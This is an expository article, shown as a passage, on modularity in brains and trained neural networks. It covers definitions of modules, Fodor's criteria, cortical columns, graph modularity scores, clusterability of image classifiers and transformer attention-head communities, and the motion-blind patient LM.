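# Modularity in cortical circuits and in trained neural networks

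## What counts as a module in a brain or a network

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts distinguishable by their connections, their function, or both. Scientists have argued since the nineteenth century over how modular the brain is. Machine-learning researchers now ask the same about artificial neural networks, partly in the hope that networks with separable parts would be easier to inspect. "Module" has at least five meanings in this literature, and a brain or a network can be modular in one sense but not another.

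### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the combined input is strong enough. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, and most experiments treat this rate as the neuron's response. The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Anatomists divide it into patches called areas, which differ in their cell structure, wiring or the signals they receive. For example, the primary visual cortex is the area where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

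An artificial neural network is a mathematical function described using some of this vocabulary. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation, a rough counterpart of a firing rate. The weights set how strongly one unit influences another, and training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors. In most networks, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. A recurrent network also feeds a layer's activity back into that layer at the next time step.

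### Five meanings of "module"

In network science, a module is a group of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the outside. This definition does not include what the group does. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), a study of recurrent networks, separates structure from function by computing the same modularity score twice. The first score is computed from the network's weights and measures structural modularity. The second is computed with a method similar to the one neuroscientists use to map which brain regions are active together. The paper calls this second score functional modularity, a loose use of the term, since units whose activity rises and falls together need not do the same job.

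Neuroscientists more often use "module" to mean a part of the brain with a particular job. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) lists distinct human brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other minds and reasoning about the physical world. Such a network may consist of several patches some distance apart, so a module in this sense need not be one continuous piece of tissue.

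A module can also be a set of neurons with similar responses, wherever they are. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the representation in an area categorical if the neurons there fall into distinct clusters according to what they respond to. If the responses vary continuously instead, the neurons don't divide into distinct types.

One kind of module does not need a separate group of neurons. Suppose two units have activations *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, where *c* depends only on the colour of an image and *s* only on its shape. Each unit responds to both colour and shape, so they cannot be sorted into a colour group and a shape group. But the sum of the two activations is 2*c* and the difference is 2*s*. If an experimenter forces the sum to zero and leaves the difference alone, the activations become *s* and −*s*. This removes the colour signal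 but keeps the shape signal. The sum and the difference are directions in the space of the pair's joint activity, and a set of such directions spans a subspace. A computation can therefore be modular even when single neurons are not specialised. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that researchers have often confused a lack of specialisation in single neurons with a lack of modularity in the computation.

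The fifth meaning is older than most of this work and much more demanding. It comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

### Fodor's modules and the views around them

Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) describes parts of the mind, and only indirectly parts of the brain. It gives nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reviews: domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited access for the rest of the mind, speed, informational encapsulation, shallow outputs, fixed neural architecture, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic course of development. A system counts as a module if it has most of these to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation matters most.

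Domain specificity means that the system handles a narrow class of inputs, such as faces or sentences. Informational encapsulation means that the system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes an input. The classic illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and knows they are equal.

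Fodor held that perception and language are modular in this way but that reasoning is not. He argued that anything a person knows may bear on whether to accept a new belief, and that how well a belief is supported depends on the person's whole system of beliefs. A mechanism that settles beliefs therefore cannot be cut off from the rest of memory. Critics have mostly disputed his claim about perception. For example, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, which is hard to explain if the visual system is closed to sound.

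Evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, argued that the entire mind is modular, including reasoning. They held that natural selection favours specialised problem-solvers over a general one. This thesis, called massive modularity, survived only because its defenders weakened the definition of a module. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, its most thorough defender, dropped Fodor's encapsulation requirement, and *Modularity in cognition*, by the psychologists Barrett and Kurzban, made functional specialisation central. Even with the weaker definition, the general arguments for the thesis are not strong. Carruthers's argument from design, for instance, requires that evolution can modify the parts of a complex organism separately, but the number of lungs in an animal depends on the same developmental machinery as its left-right symmetry. Some of the dispute may also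 have been verbal, with one side defending specialisation and the other attacking encapsulation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement about this too.

Connectionists rejected both pictures. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, trace the movement's influence to the book on parallel distributed processing by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their group, which appeared a few years after Fodor's. In this view, the brain is a distributed system of neurons that organise themselves to produce higher functions, and there may be no separate part for any one function. Today's artificial networks descend from that tradition, though people now search them for modules. Findings of neural reuse later added to the doubts about specialisation. The fusiform face area, which many researchers had tied to faces alone, also takes part in perceiving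 cars and birds.

Kvalsund and Lepperød point out that AI researchers have never agreed on a definition of a module either. Some mean a specialized part with few outside connections. Others mean a repeated building block, as in neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex consists of many near-identical columns of neurons whose functions depend on their inputs. Repetition alone is not one of the properties at issue here.

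Neuroscientists use "module" in a much weaker sense than Fodor did. They count a patch of cortex on which face recognition depends as a module even if beliefs, memories and sounds all influence it. From here on, "module" has this weaker meaning of a part of a system that can be set apart by its connections, its function or both. Structural modularity means that the wiring divides into groups with many connections within them and few between them. Functional modularity means that different functions depend on separable parts, so damage can disrupt one function and spare another. Evidence for either kind of modularity is not evidence for encapsulation.

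### Built-in and emergent modules

Engineers can build modules into a network. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains separate blocks of units and a routing mechanism that sends each input to a few of them. Other networks have no such built-in divisions, and any modular structure that appears in them during training is called emergent. The existence of separate blocks in a mixture-of-experts model reflects only its designers' choices, though what each block ends up doing may not. Separate groups in an ordinary network would reflect the task, the data or the training process, so they would be much more informative about why modules arise. The distinction between built-in and emergent modules is less clear in a brain, because evolution, development and learning all shape the same tissue. Fodor took his modules to be largely innate.

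### Selectivity and causal dependence

Selectivity is how much more strongly a neuron or unit responds to one kind of input or task variable than to others. A face-selective neuron, for example, fires more for faces than for houses. Many neurons respond to more than one variable. *Differential clustering of visual and choice- and saccade-related activity* reports that of 493 neurons in V3A, a visual area of the macaque cortex, 31% were selective for visual stimuli only, 8% were active only in connection with saccades (rapid eye movements), 49% showed both properties and 12% neither. The 49% have mixed selectivity, meaning that each neuron responds to a combination of variables. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, researchers coined the term to describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during a complex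 task.

Researchers often use selectivity, which is fairly easy to measure, as a proxy for whether a function depends on particular neurons. But a neuron may respond to faces only because it receives a copy of a signal that other cells use, in which case losing it would change nothing. Another may respond weakly to everything and still be indispensable. Testing whether a function depends on certain neurons requires damaging or silencing them and seeing what fails. The equivalent in an artificial network is ablation, in which the experimenter sets part of the activity to zero, or replaces it with other values, and tests the network again.

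The preferred pattern of evidence is a double dissociation, a term that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. Damage to part A impairs one function and spares another, and damage to part B does the reverse. In these invented scores, out of 100, the pattern is about as clean as it could be:

| | Recognising faces | Reading words |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 95 | 95 |
| Damage to part A | 40 | 93 |
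| Damage to part B | 94 | 45 |

Without the bottom row, this would be a single dissociation, which isn't enough to show that part A is the face module. The face test might just be harder, so that any general loss of capacity shows up there first. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) compares this to locomotion, where many people can walk normally but hardly run, even though both use the same legs. The bottom row rules out a difference in difficulty as the explanation, because if one system handled both tasks and faces were the harder one, damage that ruined reading would ruin face recognition too.

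Even with two patients, a double dissociation requires each patient to beat the other on one test. In the table, damage to part B leaves the better face score (94 against 40), and damage to part A leaves the better reading score (93 against 45). It isn't enough for one patient to do better on faces than on reading and the other to do the reverse. The philosopher Martin Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that damage to a single system serving both tests can produce that pattern. Suppose face recognition withstands mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while reading declines steadily. A mildly injured patient might then score 90 on faces and 70 on reading, and a severely injured patient 20 and 40. The first does better on faces and the second does better on reading, but the first beats the second on both tests.

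A crossover still doesn't prove that there are separate modules. Davies treats the step from one to the other as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. Two components might both serve both tasks, with one task depending more on the first component and the other task on the second. A crossover could also occur with no separate components at all. One patient may see well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another may see well at 15 but not at 9, yet nobody would conclude that the brain has a module for vision at 9 degrees.

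Chater and Ganis studied damage to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory and whose design they knew completely. A flip-flop can pass on a stream of inputs as they arrive, or hold one input and ignore the rest. Of the 30 ways they damaged it, five abolished only the passing-on, nine abolished only the holding, and sixteen abolished both. The circuit has seven logic gates and no separate subsystem for either task, although this double dissociation would suggest one module for each. Double dissociations may be a more reliable guide to the structure of larger systems, in which no single break flips the whole output. But showing that two functions can fail separately does not, by itself, establish how the machinery behind them is laid out.

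Artificial networks have a large advantage for this kind of test because an experimenter can damage one, restore it exactly, damage it somewhere else and run the same two tests each time. Human patients usually have one injury each, and accident or illness determines its location.

### The activity matrix

Clusters of neurons and subspaces of activity may sound like unrelated ideas, but researchers look for both in the same table. Posani and colleagues begin with an activity matrix, which has one row per neuron and one column per experimental condition. An invented example, with four neurons, four images and responses in spikes per second:

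| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Neuron 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each row describes a neuron. Neuron 1 fires for red whatever the shape and neuron 2 for circles whatever the colour, so both have pure selectivity. Neuron 3 has linear mixed selectivity, because its rate is the average of the first two. Neuron 4 fires strongly only for the red circle. Adding a colour effect to a shape effect cannot produce that pattern, so its mixed selectivity is nonlinear. (*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains the distinctions with a similar set of four neurons.) Each row of four numbers is also a point in a four-dimensional space with one axis per condition. With thousands of neurons, we can ask whether they come in types by checking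 whether their points form clumps.

Each column gives the state of the whole population under one condition. The red circle produces the state (10, 10, 10, 10) and the blue square produces (2, 2, 2, 2). These states are points in a different space, which has one axis per neuron and contains the subspaces of population activity. Without neuron 4, the four points would lie in a plane, since neuron 3 adds nothing to what neurons 1 and 2 already supply. Neuron 4 moves the red circle's point off that plane.

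The extra dimension lets a downstream cell group the images in a new way. If the cell adds up its inputs with fixed weights and fires when the total passes a threshold, no choice of weights on neurons 1 to 3 alone lets it separate the red circle and the blue square from the other two images. Adding neuron 4 makes this possible, because twice the rate of neuron 4 minus the rates of neurons 1 and 2 is 0 for the red circle and the blue square and −8 for the other two.

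Posani and colleagues point out that, in a matrix of neural responses with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition, the rows can in principle form clusters or not, regardless of whether the columns occupy few dimensions or many. Finding no distinct types of neuron therefore does not show whether the population's activity occupies few dimensions or many.

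## Modules as densely connected groups of neurons

Structural modularity depends only on which neurons connect to which. An activity matrix does not show this, because it records only how neurons respond. The best-known candidate for a structural module in cortex is the column, although the neuroscientists who discovered columns recorded responses and could not trace the connections.

### Cortical columns

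In the mid-1950s, Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the cat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and other bodily sensations. When his electrode went straight down through the cortex, the neurons along its path tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) explains that he introduced the term "column" to relate these responses to the vertical bands of cells visible in stained tissue. Connections running up and down through the cortex are much denser than those running sideways, which gives the idea some support. Mountcastle later made the column the repeated unit in his proposal about the whole cortex.

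David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found two kinds of column in the visual cortex. Neurons in an orientation column respond best to lines at one angle, which usually shifts slightly from one column to the next. Neurons in an ocular dominance column respond mainly to one eye, and columns for the left and right eyes alternate across the surface. A hypercolumn is a block of cortex with columns for the full range of angles and both eyes.

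Ocular dominance columns have a clear basis in the wiring. Axons, the output fibres of neurons, run from a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus to alternating bands for the two eyes. The neurons in a band are grouped by their shared input, which doesn't imply that they have many connections with one another. Rodents have modules with more obvious edges in the part of their cortex that handles touch, where neurons form discrete clusters called barrels that each respond mainly to one whisker. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes modular patterns in many other mammals, including cats, echidnas and the platypus.

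None of this shows that columns have a function. In a 2005 review, the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". According to *The life of the cortical column*, they based this on ambiguities in the concept, conflicting evidence and comparisons between species. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* gives two such comparisons. Tree shrews have no ocular dominance columns, and in squirrel monkeys these columns vary considerably between animals and even within one animal. Ocular dominance columns keep the two eyes' inputs apart, which might help with binocular vision, but this remains a hypothesis. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Purves and colleagues, who went further and called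 columnar patterns "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation". A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another.

The species comparisons show that a mammal can see without ocular dominance columns. They don't show that the columns have no function in the animals that have them, and they don't address orientation columns or barrels. Defenders of the column point out, in *Columnar connectome* for example, that its tens of thousands of neurons share a preference, so a single stimulus can drive them all together. But this shared selectivity doesn't establish that any function depends on the neurons being grouped. Haueis and Margulies propose judging the concept of the column by its central goal, which was to identify a building block common to all of the cortex. They think researchers should retire a concept that persistently fails at its central goal, and Haueis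 has called for retiring this one.

### Modularity and normalised cut

With a full map of the connections, we can look for dense groups directly and score how distinct they are. Two common scores are modularity and normalised cut. Both are easy to calculate for a graph with six nodes, in which A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single edge joins C to D. The graph has seven edges. A node's degree is its number of edges, so C and D have degree 3 and the other nodes have degree 2. The natural division puts each triangle in its own group.

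Modularity, written *Q*, comes from the network scientists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. It is the fraction of edges that lie inside groups, minus the fraction we would expect there if the edges were random but every node kept its degree:

*Q* = Σ [ *L*/*m* − (*D*/2*m*)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. *L* is the number of edges inside a group, *D* is the total degree of its nodes, and *m* is the number of edges in the whole graph. The second term is roughly the fraction of edges that would fall inside the group if every edge were cut in half and the 2*m* loose ends were rejoined at random. Each end belongs to the group with probability *D*/2*m*, so both ends of a new edge belong to it with probability of about (*D*/2*m*)². In the example, each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179. The two triangles together give *Q* = 0.357.

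To calculate the normalised cut, from the computer scientists Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik, we divide the number of edges that leave each group by the group's total degree and add the results. One edge leaves each triangle, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.286. Clear groups produce a high *Q* and a low normalised cut. When some connections are stronger than others, we replace the counts in both formulas with sums of connection strengths.

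Neither number means much without a baseline. *Q* already subtracts a chance level, but that correction is only right for a division chosen in advance. Researchers normally search for the division with the highest *Q*, which can be above zero even in a graph with no real groups. For example, we can rewire the two triangles into a ring of six nodes with one extra edge joining two opposite nodes. This graph has the same degrees and still has seven edges, but it has no triangles. Its best division has a *Q* of 0.122, and its lowest normalised cut for two groups is 0.7. Those values are fairer comparisons for the two triangles than zero, though a proper baseline would use many rewired graphs.

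The normalised cut has no term that corrects for chance, and it rises with the number of groups. If we divide a large graph into *k* groups without regard to its wiring, the normalised cut will be about *k* − 1. Uneven connection strengths can also mislead, because a few very strong connections can create tight groups by chance. Researchers therefore randomise the network many times, keeping some of its properties fixed, and score each randomised version in the same way as the original. A null model specifies how to randomise the network and which properties to keep fixed. Those properties determine what a difference between the original network and the randomised versions can show.

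### Wiring maps of brains

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* reports that the best number of modules for the worm's connectome, the map of connections in its nervous system, is 10. The worm's neurons have few connections, and standard methods for finding modules can fail on such sparse graphs. The study instead used random walks that never go straight back along the edge they have just taken. On artificial graphs with known groups, matched to the connectome in size and density, this method recovered the groups better than methods based on ordinary random walks.

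*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analysed a map of the fruit fly's far larger brain, with about 130,000 neurons and millions of connections. It found that 30% of the neurons form a rich club, a set of highly connected neurons that also connect heavily to one another. Some rich-club neurons may gather signals from much of the brain or broadcast signals to it. A rich club is densely connected, but its members can also connect other groups to each other, so finding one isn't evidence that the brain divides into separate parts.

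Dense groups could also form simply because neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* tests how much distance explains about the network of fly brain regions. In its null model, the probability of a connection falls exponentially with distance, a rule already known to apply in macaques, mice and rats. The model accurately predicted how many links regions have, how often two regions connected to a third also connect to each other, and how many steps separate regions on average.

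It failed to reproduce the large cliques, which are sets of regions that all connect to one another. The largest clique in the real network contains 43 of the 75 regions, and the 31 cliques of that size together include 53 regions. A clique that covers more than half of the regions is nearly the opposite of a division into modules. However, this analysis treats weak and strong connections alike, so the strong connections might still form groups. Since distance alone predicts much of the local clustering, a high *Q* in a brain could also reflect little more than where its neurons are.

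As a null model, *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration* keeps the fly's wiring unchanged and shuffles the module labels 100 times. Neurons in the same module tended to have more similar inputs than neurons grouped by the shuffled labels. The modules are therefore not arbitrary, but this is a weak test, because groups found by a search will usually score better than shuffled ones even in a random graph.

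Researchers use MRI scans to infer the fibre bundles that link regions of the human brain, but the scans don't show individual neurons. *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* combines the networks inferred from 327 people's scans. One version of its null model rewires the connections within modules separately from those between modules, so the randomised network is exactly as modular as the original. Researchers can use this network to test whether modularity accounts for how well an artificial network with the brain's wiring performs, but not whether the brain is modular.

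### Clusters in image classifiers

Experimenters can read every connection in an artificial network directly from its weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used these weights to look for modular structure that had emerged in networks trained to classify images. They turned each network into a graph with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights between them as edge strengths. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, each node was a channel, the full set of outputs from one filter.

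They divided each graph into 12 clusters with spectral clustering. This method uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to place strongly connected nodes near each other, then groups the nodes by position. This approximates the division with the lowest normalised cut, which is too hard to find exactly in a large graph. For the baseline, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times (100 times for the largest networks) and clustered each shuffled version. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer but randomises their arrangement.

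Many of the tests involved pruning, which removes weak connections during the last part of training until only 10% of the weights are left. The researchers also varied the method of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Dropout does this by switching off random units during training, and L1 regularisation by penalising the total size of the weights. These are some of the results, averaged over the networks trained in each condition:

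| Network and training | Normalised cut | Average after shuffling | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits, pruned | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with L1 regularisation | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits, dropout, pruned | 10.267 | 10.073 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 images, dropout, pruned | 6.341 | 7.977 | 5 of 5 |
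| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 7.800 | 8.213 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1 of 1 |

Trained networks are often more clusterable than their shuffled versions. None of the small convolutional networks passed this test after pruning, whatever the regularisation. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, passed reliably only with both dropout and pruning. All six of the larger networks trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, although the difference for ResNet-50 was only 0.06.

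The clusters are also weakly separated. Dividing the normalised cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters. For the digit networks with dropout, this share is about 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

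Even so, the clusters seem to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on images of random noise with random labels. These networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When trained for longer on only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorised all the labels. All ten were then more clusterable than every one of their shuffles.

Clusterability also depended on the task. In one test, each image showed two unrelated digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In another, both halves showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. After pruning, the adding networks scored 8.460 against 9.181 for their shuffles, and the naming networks 8.923 against 9.036. This fits the idea that clusters form when parts of a task can run in parallel. But contrary to what the researchers expected, networks trained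 on two unrelated sets of images, digits and vertical lines, were less clusterable than networks trained on the lines alone.

### What the clusters do

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters have functions of their own. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of equally many neurons from the same layer. In one test, they disconnected the piece and measured how much the network's accuracy fell overall and for each class of image. In another, they used optimisation to create an image that excited the whole piece as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite all the neurons in a piece, those neurons probably detect related features.

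More pieces were unusually important than chance would explain. But the typical piece was often no more important than a random set, and in the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was less important. The pieces responded strongly to single images, which suggests that their neurons process related features. They showed almost no specialisation for particular classes, and losing one tended to affect the classes more evenly than losing a random set did. This is weak evidence of functional modularity. The clusters are related to function, but the tests don't identify what any cluster does. Clusters based on correlated activity gave similar results to clusters based on weights.

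Such mixed results may arise partly because units can be functionally similar either in the inputs they respond to or in their effect on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity. They trained more than 300 small networks on handwritten digits and measured both kinds. The upstream measures compared how units' activity varied across images and how sensitive it was to small changes in an image. The downstream measures compared how changes in the units affected the network's final layer or its error. They then grouped the units in each hidden layer by maximising *Q* on graphs whose edges represented similarity between units, so this *Q* does not measure structural modularity.

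The researchers expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Training increased that agreement only slightly. An upstream measure might group two units because both respond to a slanted stroke, while a downstream measure separates them because one raises the network's score for a 7 and the other lowers its score for a 0.

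Dropout raised *Q* more than any other form of regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, although the effect was smaller in wider networks. They had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can replace a unit that dropout removes. They suggest this may explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. If so, part of that clusterability comes from redundant units rather than from clusters performing different functions.

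### Communities in language models

Image classifiers of this kind are small by current standards. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) looked for groups in the weights of language models. A transformer, the standard design for these models, processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads are not directly connected. Each adds its output to a shared set of numbers called the residual stream, which heads in later layers read from.

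Wang therefore had to calculate how well one head can pass information to another. If *W* is the matrix that determines what a head writes and *R* is the matrix that determines what a later head reads, their coupling is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *C* ranges from 0 to 1. It is high when the later head is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes most strongly.

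The choice of baseline also mattered here. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads, 47% of the possible connections were significantly stronger than they would be if the heads read and wrote in random directions. A graph with so many edges would be of little use, so Wang kept only the connections that were exceptionally strong compared with others of the same type spanning the same number of layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512. The Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to increase *Q*, then divided the heads into five communities. The division was stable across ten runs, and each community covered at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

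One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To test copying, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured how much better it predicted the repeat than the original. Freezing the outputs of the 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this advantage. Freezing five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so other heads in the community must contribute to copying too. Wang repeated the ablation in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, though in the larger ones the community can include more than half of the heads in a layer.

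This is much stronger evidence that wiring and function are linked than the image classifiers provided, because a group found from the weights alone contained almost everything needed for copying. But it is not a double dissociation, because Wang ablated only one community, whose function was known in advance.

Other studies of language models look for groups in activity or interactions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) links each unit to the 20 others whose activity correlates most strongly with its own and searches that graph for communities. Such communities could exist even if the wiring had no divisions. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) uses the Louvain algorithm to group parts of language models and compares the groups with cognitive skills. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026)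 studies interactions between attention heads in the Qwen models. It reports that information-preserving interactions divide into communities more clearly than information-transforming ones, which link heads across the model.

### Whether wiring groups imply functional groups

Researchers can build a network with a known degree of structural modularity and test whether its parts specialise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used two subnetworks of 100 units each. Every unit connected to all the others in its own subnetwork, and they controlled the fraction *p* of possible connections between the two subnetworks. Each subnetwork received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The subnetworks could therefore divide the work almost completely, with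 each recognising its own digit and sending the other only whether that digit was odd or even.

For this design, *Q* = (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*)). It is 0 when every possible connection is present and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the subnetworks disappear. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- They retrained only the last stage of a subnetwork's output and tested how well it could name each digit.
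- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that were most useful for naming one digit, and checked which subnetwork those weights were in.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a subnetwork's activity remained.

All three measures rose as the connections became sparser. The weight measure rose first, though not substantially until *Q* was about 0.4. The retraining and activity measures began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, when *p* was below 1%. A network with a *Q* of 0.35, close to the score of the two triangles, could have little or no specialisation.

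Each subnetwork has 100 units, so there are 10,000 possible connections from each one to the other. Even 1% of these is 100 connections, and the task requires the subnetworks to exchange only one bit. *Q* depends on the proportion of connections that cross between groups, but even a small proportion can carry enough information to mix the groups' functions.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the test with modules of 25 units and added an ablation measure. Again they found only weak specialisation even when *Q* was above 0.4. They also found that sparse connections are not enough for specialisation if the task doesn't separate cleanly. When the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialise, since recognising one digit reveals much about the other. When both modules saw both digits, module size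 mattered most, and the modules specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits.

Specialisation could also change from moment to moment. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. Once both digits had appeared, each module specialised in its own digit. This specialisation then faded as the modules exchanged information, and it faded faster when there were more connections between them.

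These were small networks with simple tasks, and a brain or a language model might behave differently. But they show that a moderately high *Q* does not guarantee functional modularity. Similarly, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters reduces accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. The community that Wang found in GPT-2 did have a function, but an ablation was needed to show it. Inferring a high *Q* from functional modularity is no safer. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation only in the two modules they had built, and acknowledge that they could have missed specialised groups of units spread across both.

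## Regions of cortex with specialised functions

Most research on specialised regions of the human cortex starts from a function, such as seeing motion or recognising faces, and looks for the tissue on which that function depends. Researchers studying wiring instead start from a group of neurons and then investigate what the group does. The research on specialised regions therefore provides evidence about functional modularity, regardless of how the tissue is wired.

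### How a region earns a functional label

Brain damage gives the most direct evidence that a function depends on a region, but strokes and injuries rarely stay within one cortical area. They also destroy fibres beneath the cortex, which can disable an intact region elsewhere. Patients can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the function it measures. For example, someone with large blind patches may lose track of a moving object because it keeps disappearing into them. In *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision*, Zihl and Heywood (2015) therefore require a deficit to be specific, meaning that no other visual or mental problem explains it, and selective, meaning that it is the only deficit the damage caused.

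Functional MRI detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It measures them in voxels, blocks a few millimetres across that each contain a very large number of neurons. To find a region, researchers scan someone in two conditions that differ in the function of interest and select the voxels that respond more in one of them. They call this contrast a localiser, and then test the selected voxels with new material. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings*, localise regions separately in each person because their positions vary between people and do not line up with the folds of the cortex. Averaging data across people first can blur neighbouring regions together.

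A localiser only identifies a region relative to the conditions compared. Voxels that respond more to faces than to houses might be responding to rounded shapes, or to living things. As with single neurons, a response during a task doesn't show that the region is necessary for the task. Electrode recordings have the same limitation, although they are faster and can be much finer in scale. In humans, they also come mostly from patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, so medical needs determine where the electrodes go.

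Electrical stimulation can provide causal evidence because it intervenes on neural activity. In some monkey experiments, weak currents biased the animals' decisions towards the feature that neurons at the stimulated site responded to most strongly, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in the visual cortex. But stimulation can also change activity far from the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any of four of these regions reduced face selectivity in distant regions, some in the other hemisphere. A change in perception therefore shows that the stimulated site can influence a function, but the critical processing may happen elsewhere.

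### Motion blindness and area MT/V5

Area MT, also called V5, lies near the point where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. In the 1970s, the neurobiologist Semir Zeki found that neurons in the corresponding area of the rhesus monkey respond to motion, mostly in a particular direction. This suggested that damage to the area might destroy motion vision without affecting the rest of vision, but nobody had convincingly described such a patient.

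A 43-year-old patient known as LM came to Josef Zihl in Munich in 1980, about a year and a half after blocked veins had damaged both sides of her brain. She said that people and cars were "suddenly here and then there". Tea looked frozen as she poured it. She avoided watching people's faces while they talked because their lips seemed to jump up and down.

Her visual fields, acuity, colour discrimination and recognition of objects and faces were all normal, but her motion vision was impaired. In one test, a target moved across 10 degrees of her visual field (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2) and then passed behind a mask. She pressed a key when she thought it had reached a marker on the far side. Her accuracy dropped once the target moved faster than 6 degrees per second, both in 1982 and when Zihl's group repeated the test in 1990. The sight of her moving hand also disturbed her when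 she wrote. A sample of handwriting took her 4 seconds with her eyes closed and 26 seconds with them open, a difference that is hard to explain as general slowness.

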